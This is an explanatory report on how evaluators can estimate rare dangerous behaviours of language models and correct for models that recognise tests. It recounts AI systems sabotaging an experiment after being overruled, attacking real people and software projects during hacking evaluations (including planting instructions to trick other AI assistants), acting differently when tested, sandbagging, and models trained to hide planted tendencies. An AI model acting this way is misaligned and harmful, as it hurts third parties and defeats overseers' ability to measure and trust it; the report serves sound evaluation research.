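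Stricter targets are impractical to verify by counting clean runs. Showing that a model meets the earlier one-year target of 3 failures in a trillion tasks would take about a trillion runs without a failure. At ten cents each, these would cost $100 billion, and they equal more than 270 years of use at ten million tasks a day. If the developer then retrains the model, it must start the count again unless it can show that retraining did not affect the behaviour. A developer that claims such a rate must therefore be relying on another argument, such as extrapolation from less severe failures, and the oversight body should ask to see it.

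## Estimating behaviours too rare to appear in tests

Counting failures uses very little of the information in a test run. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A model that gave a harmless answer may have had a one in a million chance of giving a harmful one, and these probabilities can help an evaluator detect that. Researchers have used them, and other clues, to estimate failure rates well below the upper limit that a test with no failures can establish. Some extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskiest in a large deployment. Others sample from an altered model that misbehaves often and then correct for the alteration, or estimate the rate of a severe behaviour in steps, through a series of milder ones. All these methods need fewer test runs because they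 make assumptions, which an oversight body has to accept if it uses the estimate.

### Extrapolating to more queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise complies, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, but testers who sampled one answer would almost certainly record the query as safe. Much of the risk in a deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The highest value is likely to rise as users send more queries, and the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, found that it does so fairly regularly.

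Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

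The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume it follows the one called the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is straight on this scale.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4, and if the line is straight, it halves again with every further tenfold increase in queries.

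| Queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² (1%) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ (10%) |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁵ (32%) |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the behaviour. Among 100,000 queries from the same source, the worst query would produce it about one time in ten.

The researchers tried this on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the tested model would give one fixed harmful sentence, or a revealing keyword in it, because this takes one calculation per query instead of thousands of samples. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business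 gives a model, and asked the model two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of only the top ten.

| Forecast | Average error, top-ten fit | Average error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
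| Elicitation probability of the worst harmful query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of harmful queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1.7 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50. For the worst harmful query, 72% of individual forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The top-ten fit was too low 34% of the time and the log-normal fit 72%.

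A model can word harmful information in many ways, so a fixed sentence is a crude stand-in for it. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained the keyword. Their forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average. In three out of four cases, the researchers correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%.

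These experiments projected to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. At that ratio, a test of 1,000 queries projects to a million, which a model handling ten million tasks a day would reach in less than two and a half hours. To cover a year of that use without projecting further than the experiments did, an evaluator would need about 3.7 million test queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but checking this would have cost too much.

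The forecast also depends on which ten queries happen to score highest, and it assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption is false, for example because attackers change their approach after a refusal. The method would completely miss a behaviour with its own separate trigger. If a model plants security flaws only in code for one particular company, and one task in a million involves that company, the scores of the other tasks show no sign of the problem.

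### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling is an older technique that engineers and financial analysts use to estimate the chance of rare losses and breakdowns. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The rate of the behaviour is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Now take a second model that gives answer x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

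rate = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the second model, with each bad answer counted as p(x)/q(x) of a failure instead of one whole failure. An evaluator can therefore sample from a model that misbehaves constantly and still estimate how often the original misbehaves. The estimate is correct on average as long as the second model can produce every bad answer that the original can.

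Suppose a coding model can plant a flaw in two places, and an evaluator has made an altered copy that does so half the time.

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean code | 99.999% | 50% | not needed |
| Flaw in the password check | 8 in a million | 40% | 0.00002 |
| Flaw in the file upload | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 |

In 1,000 runs, the altered model plants about 500 flaws. Each flaw counts as 0.00002 of a failure, so the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the original model's true rate. The typical error is about 3%. The evaluator would need about 100 million runs to get the same precision by counting the original model's failures.

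The example works well because the alteration made both flaws more likely by the same factor, 50,000. Suppose instead that the altered model plants the upload flaw almost half the time and the password flaw only once in 10,000 runs. The password flaw now has a weight of 0.08. About nine times in ten, a set of 1,000 runs will not include it, and the estimate will be 2 in a million, a fifth of the true value. If the flaw appears once, the estimate jumps to 82 in a million, about eight times the true value. The method is still correct on average, but an evaluator who runs it once will probably underestimate the risk. The evaluator would also see no warning of this in the runs, because every flaw in them would have the same small weight.

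Long answers make this worse. An answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so a 5% difference in the same direction on each of 200 tokens compounds to a factor of about 17,000.

### Searching for rare inputs, and doing without them

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on tiny language models whose true output rates they could measure. The models had one, two or four layers and always wrote their most likely next token, so chance entered only through the input, a string of randomly drawn tokens. The task was to estimate how often a model would respond with a particular token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on more than four billion inputs to establish the true rates, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method a budget of about 65,000 runs, too few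 for ordinary sampling to find most of these responses even once.

The importance samplers searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. They used gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the model's output. One version adjusted each input position separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time while taking account of the whole input. It did better on the larger models, probably because they respond more to combinations of tokens.

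A search of this kind is useless if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic scrambling function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output can be estimated by treating the function as random. They therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which needs no example of the behaviour. This method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. They recorded the final activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,000 runs could yield about four billion. The estimate is the share of artificial activations that would make the model write the target token.

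Importance sampling performed best in this comparison, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. The work was done at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is more interested in activation extrapolation and says it did not try more advanced sampling methods for that reason. Importance sampling's lead might be larger with those methods. To compute the scores, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, a correction nobody could make in practice. They did this because many of the estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula can't handle.

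In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a score that allows estimates of zero. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent and may both take extreme values at once. Their own method was less biased and usually performed best when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation could perform best because it tended to overestimate.

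Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates. This is understandable, but the estimate then includes a safety margin of unknown size. A regulator that wants a margin would do better to ask for the least biased estimate and openly add its own margin.

### Harmful answers to a given query

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to full answers from safety-trained models with up to about 14 billion parameters, a case closer to weapons advice than single tokens from tiny models. The UK's AISI supported the work with a grant. To show how much a single answer can miss, the researchers first put 313 harmful requests to five models, with no tricks to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when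 it wrote its most likely response, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

Angell and colleagues used activation steering to make an unsafe copy of a model. They computed the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, and added a multiple of it while the model was generating text. Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but also answers that the original would almost never give, which makes the weights erratic. They therefore made the copy more like the original, either by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

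The resulting estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. This saving is useful, though much smaller than in the coding example, and the researchers could check it only for probabilities large enough to measure with 10,000 ordinary answers.

Angell and colleagues also used the method to measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had xAI's Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion. For one of the rewrites it was 0.15%, or 300 million times higher. The lower figure is too small to confirm by sampling, so the ratio may be far off. Still, a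 low estimate for one wording is very weak evidence about the risk when the next user asks for the same thing in different words. Angell and colleagues therefore estimated the risk for many wordings and extrapolated from those, as Jones and colleagues had done. Using 30% of the rewrites, they could predict reasonably well how likely the riskiest of the remaining queries was to exceed various levels of risk.

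Reweighting does not correct the AI judge's false alarms, which can outnumber real cases when the behaviour is very rare. People therefore still need to read the flagged answers, especially those with large weights.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of much rarer events by retraining the copy instead of steering it (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). Their training pushes the copy towards the behaviour while penalising it for moving too far from the original. The training needs only a signal that tends to rise as the behaviour becomes more likely, not examples of the behaviour itself. If the behaviour is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the signal could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command.

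To check their estimates against true probabilities, Yang and colleagues mostly studied whether a given token appears anywhere in the output. They could calculate this probability precisely by adding up the chances that the model assigned to the token at each step, even in runs where the token never appeared. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute used for training. On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, 95% of the estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

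These are the best-checked results at such low probabilities, but they come from models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and from events with a nearly perfect training signal. The researchers found that errors grow as the signal matches the event less closely. They also warn that well-behaved weights are not proof that the copy covers every important route to the behaviour. This gap is serious for sabotage, where the worry is partly about methods that no one has thought of.

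In a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the model Qwen 3 4B with a copy that no longer tends to refuse requests. At each token, the blend averages the two models' raw scores, giving the original a weight of α. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common, then extrapolate to α = 1, the unaltered model. In their data, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If the rate were 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line would reach one in 100,000 at α = 1.

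The saving of up to 30 times was measured on ranking requests, not on estimating a rate. Pernice and Aranguri took requests with which the model never complied in 100 attempts, and tested how well each method could separate those that got at least one compliant response in 100,000 attempts from those that got none. Their measure depends only on the ranking, so a method that made every probability 100 times too high would score just as well. They also report beating importance sampling, but they sampled directly from the unsafe copy, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found to reduce errors. Their method is a promising way to decide which requests to test further, but an oversight body has little reason yet to trust the probabilities it produces, particularly as the straight line was observed in one pair of models.

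### Approaching the behaviour in stages

Structural engineers estimate the chance of a collapse by breaking it into steps that are each fairly likely. If one storm in ten heavily strains a building, and one heavily strained building in ten cracks, the chance that a storm cracks the building is one in 100. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do the same for language models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using a method called RARETRAP. It needs only the model's answers, so they could run it on commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

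They studied two behaviours that waste computing power, extremely long answers and extremely repetitive ones. The run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, with a target of 20,000 tokens, went as follows:

1. They sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping a change only if the new answer still had at least 878 tokens. This gave a new set of 1,000, the longest tenth of which reached 1,719 tokens.
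3. They repeated this from 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth reached 8,118.
4. They repeated it from 8,118 tokens, and about 335 of the 1,000 answers reached 20,000.

Multiplying the probabilities at each step, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, gives an overall probability of about one in 3,000. The run used 3,700 answers, and ordinary sampling with the same number would have found about one case.

Eshra and colleagues advertise estimates from as few as 200 answers, but only for behaviours that are not rare. They begin with 200 random prompts and stop there if at least 20 of the answers show the behaviour. That happened in 16 of the 40 tests on models with public weights, and one model ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts. The other tests took 1,900 to 3,700 answers. In four cases, they compared repeated runs with ordinary sampling, and the averages agreed. They make no claim about accuracy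 at probabilities much lower than in those four cases.

The main limitation is that the prompts are strings of tokens that no user is likely to type, and the results often depend heavily on which model is used to generate them. The researchers need a mathematical recipe for random prompts so that they can change a prompt slightly and still keep track of probabilities. They draw 200 random numbers and convert them into 40 tokens, using a small "surrogate" model's representation of its vocabulary. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B gave over-long answers to 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, and to 0.9% when a small Qwen model did.

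Each figure is valid for its own prompts, but neither estimates what would happen with real users, as Eshra and colleagues say. They recommend using a single surrogate to compare models, though even these comparisons need care. With the same surrogate and the same target of 20,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort had a rate of 1.3%, about 40 times that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a safety filter had blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, so the comparison is partly between a model and a model with a filter.

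The method also needs a score that rises gradually before the behaviour occurs. Answer length is ideal because an answer must pass 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. Sabotage has no obvious equivalent. An evaluator could ask a judge to rate how suspicious each piece of code looks, but a model that hides its sabotage well might go straight from ordinary code to a planted flaw.

Other staged methods face the same difficulty. Parulekar and Liu move through a model's activations instead of through prompts, which works for single tokens because the model gives every token a score. When Yang and colleagues tried another team's score-guided sampler on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it never reached them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), which uses a population of weighted samples, notes that when no sample reaches the event, the estimate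 is zero and provides no positive evidence about the probability. Any report of a zero rate from these methods should say how many samples reached the behaviour.

### Which methods an outside body can run

Developers have full access to their own models. Unless outside evaluators negotiate for more, they often get only what a paying customer gets, which is the model's answers and sometimes a few token probabilities.

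| Method | Access it needs | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from repeated answers (Jones and colleagues) | Answers | The riskiest queries keep following the fitted line |
| Extrapolation from a fixed sentence (Jones and colleagues) | Probability of a chosen text | The same, and the sentence represents harmful answers in general |
| Staged simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | Answers | The constructed prompts are relevant, and a score rises before the behaviour occurs |
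| Blending two models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Raw token scores of the model and an unsafe copy | The trend between the models stays straight |
| Sampling from a steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | The copy covers the original's main routes to the behaviour |
| Sampling from a retrained copy (Yang and colleagues) | Weights, and computing power for training | The same, and a suitable training signal exists |
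| Input search (Wu and Hilton) | Gradients, and so in practice weights | The search finds triggering inputs |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Activations and the final layer's weights | The two parts of the activations are independent |

An outside evaluator who sees only the model's answers can extrapolate from repeated sampling. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries would cost $10,000 at the ten cents a run assumed earlier. But 100 answers cannot distinguish an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 from zero, and the fit needs about ten queries that produce the behaviour at least once. If no query produces it, the evaluator cannot fit a line and has only the upper bound from a clean test, unless the behaviour has a gradual score that makes staged simulation possible.

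The methods that can estimate the lowest probabilities for a given query need the model's weights, which the developers of the leading commercial models keep secret. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might work without the weights if outsiders could write the beginning of the model's answer and see its token probabilities. Until then, an oversight body that wants such an estimate has to negotiate deeper access or ask the developer to produce it.

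An outsider can still check part of the developer's work using answers alone. If the developer submits estimates for thousands of queries, the oversight body could pick 20 with an estimate of about one in 1,000 and sample 10,000 answers to each, for $20,000. It should see about ten failures per query. If it sees 50, or none, it has good reason to reject the developer's figures for rarer failures as well. If the counts match, the method works at one in 1,000, but the developer still has to explain why it should work at one in a billion.

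## Correcting for models that behave differently outside tests

All the methods so far estimate how often a model behaves dangerously on the evaluator's tasks. An oversight body wants to know how often it will do so in use. The two rates can differ because users set different tasks and because a model that recognises a test may act differently in it.

One run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 illustrates the first problem. The model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard hacking test in which it has to break into a computer and retrieve hidden information. For about 1,800 actions it attacked only the intended computer. But someone had mistakenly left the exercise connected to the internet, and the model came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It broke in, downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. An evaluator who stopped the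 test after 1,500 actions would have recorded no misbehaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic described this and three similar incidents, and acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the rules.

### Models that recognise a test

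Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers look for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, or they ask the model afterwards what the task was for. The two methods can give very different results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulated hacking exercises that AISI gave to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and seven other models. The exercises were really alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves well rather than how skilled it is. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time. The 2% figure may miss suspicions that the model never wrote down, and the question itself may have prompted some of the suspicions counted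 in the 45%.

Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs and always behaves well in those. All the failures then come from the other runs, so

rate when unaware = observed rate / (1 − a)

A test with no failures also becomes less informative, because only (1 − a)n of its n runs count. The upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − a)n). For 300 clean runs, the bound is 1% if the model never recognises the test, 1.8% if it does so in 45% of runs, and 10% if it does so in 90%. Even this correction may be too small, because models probably find it easiest to recognise the scenarios with the most obvious temptations. Those scenarios are also the most likely to bring out bad behaviour, so the runs that still count would be the least likely to reveal it.

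Recognising a test can also raise the measured rate of dangerous behaviour, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would never do to real people. In the same exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs. Nobody can tell from these results how often it would do so on the real internet.

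Small samples make it hard to tell whether models behave better or worse when they suspect a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a fictional AI laboratory whose managers had overruled the model's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, and in 4 of the other 8. That difference is far too small to show that suspicion mattered. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them to suit particular models, so the rate of 11 in 20 comes from a scenario chosen partly because its rate was high.

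Evaluators can try to make their tests harder to recognise. In March 2026, Anthropic described a "realism win rate", which measures how easily audit transcripts can be told apart from real use. It used this measure to study whether giving the automated auditor real resources from deployments makes audits more convincing. The measure is useful for comparing two versions of a test, but it doesn't give the factor by which to correct a rate.

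### Replaying the July incident

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine hacking evaluation. Some of the models had targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It had also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, as it does when testing the full extent of a model's abilities. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

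If the model attacked only because it sincerely believed the maintainer was fictional, the incident would be little evidence of how it treats people it knows are real. UK AISI tested this with a replay, published on 23 October. Long tasks exceed what a model can process at once, so it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another AI model simulating the outside world's responses. Separately, they used the same edited summaries to ask the model about the maintainer and the scope of the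 exercise.

The added information changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After about four edits, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, which is compatible with any true rate above about 89%. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in most runs but still attacked in 3 of 25.

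An evaluator who had only asked Mythos 5 whether it would be wrong to attack would have expected hardly any attacks. The same gap appeared in five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in just three Anthropic models. These results are a strong reason not to estimate propensity from questionnaires about what a model considers acceptable, even though they are easy to run.

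Anthropic ran similar replays of another incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. When Anthropic added signs of a real internet at the point where the model was about to commit to that plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. But when one line stated outright that the computer was a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

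This result looks more reassuring than AISI's, perhaps partly because of where the warning appeared. Anthropic put its line directly before the model's next action, whereas AISI put its edits in a summary and then let the model continue for many turns. In a further experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed. Developers that report their model obeys a warning should also report how many turns passed between the warning and the action.

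Replays can also correct a conclusion drawn from one lucky run. In one of the incidents, an internal Anthropic research model broke into a third party's system and stopped after identifying the system as real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

All these percentages apply to a model that has already gone most of the way towards an attack. To find out how often models get that far, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting the model with a record of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic built its own version and counted any severely harmful act, including faking an identity or deceiving a person.

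| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 did by far the worst of the four models in both tests, but the two rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. The broader definition must explain some of this difference. Anthropic's automated auditor may also explain some of it, because it tries to provoke bad behaviour. If an assessor took either number as the model's rate in use, the estimate would depend on which test they chose.

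Two models can get the same result for different reasons. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 0% in AISI's exercises. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so its score might rise if attacking became easier. The zero for Opus 5.5 is hard to interpret for another reason: Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

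### How far a clean assessment should lower the estimate

Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs a broad assessment that combines audits, behavioural tests and sometimes an examination of the model's internal workings. If the assessment finds nothing, the chance that the model has a dangerous tendency falls. The size of the drop depends on assessment sensitivity, the probability that the assessment would find such a tendency if the model had one.

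Imagine 1,000 models, of which 50 have a dangerous tendency, so that the probability before the assessment is 5%. Assume that the assessment never raises a false alarm. With a sensitivity of 80%, it finds 40 of the 50 and misses 10. The other 950 models also pass, so 10 of the 960 models with clean results are dangerous, or about 1%. With a sensitivity of 30%, it misses 35, and 35 of 985 is about 3.6%. In general, for a prior probability π and a sensitivity s, Bayes' theorem gives

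P(tendency, given a clean result) = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

| Sensitivity | Prior of 1% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 15% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

False alarms have little effect on how much a clean result lowers the estimated risk. If the assessment with 80% sensitivity also flagged one safe model in five, the chance of a dangerous tendency after a clean result would be 1.3% instead of 1.0%. False alarms matter much more when the assessment flags a model, because that model would then have only a 17% chance of being dangerous.

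An assessor who is unsure of the sensitivity can use the average of the plausible values. If 30% and 80% seem equally likely, the average is 55%, and a clean result lowers a 5% prior to 2.3%. This works for one assessment but not for a series, because assessments tend to miss the same things. With a sensitivity of 30%, two clean results lower the 5% prior to 2.5% if the second assessment has its own 30% chance of finding what the first missed. If both use the same scenarios, the probability may stay at 3.6%, where the first clean result left it. Anthropic could have repeated its audits of Mythos 5 many times without finding the behaviour behind the incidents, because no audit scenario resembled the misconfigured exercises.

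Developers rarely put a number on sensitivity, though their conclusions depend on it. In April 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, which concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. The argument relied partly on a claim of high sensitivity, that the company's assessment would probably have caught the model if it had been coherently misaligned (roughly, consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own). Alexa Pan examined the argument in a July 2026 post for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Pan agreed with the conclusion, but substantially because such a model seemed unlikely to be misaligned in the first place. In Pan's view, the report often used weak evidence for the assessment's reliability, including the experiments meant to show that the model was not capable enough to evade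 monitoring. Anthropic (2026) had amended the report three days after its cover date to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

If the prior is low, the probability of dangerous behaviour after a clean result is low even when the assessment is poor at detecting it. At a prior of 1%, that probability is 0.2% if the assessment's sensitivity is 80% and 0.7% if it is 30%, two values that Pan and Anthropic might plausibly dispute. Pan similarly writes in the Redwood Research post that current assessments aren't critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. But Pan warns that the same gaps might invalidate future assessments. If the prior rises to 20% for more capable models, the same sensitivities give 4.8% and 15%, and an oversight body would need to know which sensitivity is right.

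### Planting tendencies to measure sensitivity

The obvious way to measure sensitivity is to give assessors models known to have a bad tendency and count how many they catch. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest published set of such models. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include deferring to users too readily, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a country.

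Each behaviour appears in four versions, because the researchers planted it in two ways and then trained the model to hide it in two ways. To plant it, they used either conversations in which the model showed the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents describing a model that had it. To teach the model to hide it, they collected successful attempts to make a model confess, rewrote the confessions as harmless replies, and trained the model on those replies. In the tougher variant, they also trained it against the original confessions.

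The assessor was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate | Probability after a clean result, from a prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|
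| None | 35.5% | 3.3% |
| Summaries from a standard automated audit | 30.9% | 3.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% | 2.2% |
| The same, on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession | 86.6% | 0.7% |

The last column shows what a clean result would mean if a real assessment had the same sensitivity and no false alarms. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. All 56 models have something to find, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. An agent that must make ten guesses would also make ten about a harmless model. A developer also has better investigators than Claude Haiku 4.5 and far more time.

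The variation is more informative than the averages. The tool that found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group gave only modest gains on models trained on conversations, and these gains largely disappeared when those models had the tougher training against confession. Giving an agent the summaries from the standard audit helped it recognise models that defer too readily to users (41 of 64 runs, against 17 without the summaries) but made it worse at identifying a planted concern with animal welfare (37 of 64 runs, against 60 without). Sensitivity therefore differs by tendency and by how the tendency might arise, and an assessor who wants a single figure has to weight the values by how likely each combination is.

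Five tools for looking inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, but hardly changed it on models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use, either because it rarely used the tool or because it couldn't distinguish the useful evidence from noise. Testing the tool alone would therefore overstate the sensitivity of the assessment that includes it.

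Other teams have run smaller exercises of this kind. UK AISI, for example, set up an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

Evaluators would need many more models with planted tendencies than anyone has built to show that an assessment has very high sensitivity. For a clean result to lower a 5% prior to 0.1%, the assessment needs a sensitivity of about 98%. By the rule of three, showing this requires testing about 160 such models with no misses. Even a perfect score on all 56 AuditBench models would only show that the assessment misses fewer than about 5% of them, and only if the models counted as independent trials even though they share 14 behaviours.

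The main objection to all such tests is that planted tendencies may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. They may be easier to find because the training is narrow and leaves traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple techniques recovered the content of some models' training documents. Several planted behaviours, such as flattery, also appear in ordinary conversation. Planted tendencies may be harder to find because the researchers trained the models not to confess. A natural tendency might come without such training, or it might be much better disguised than any that researchers have planted.

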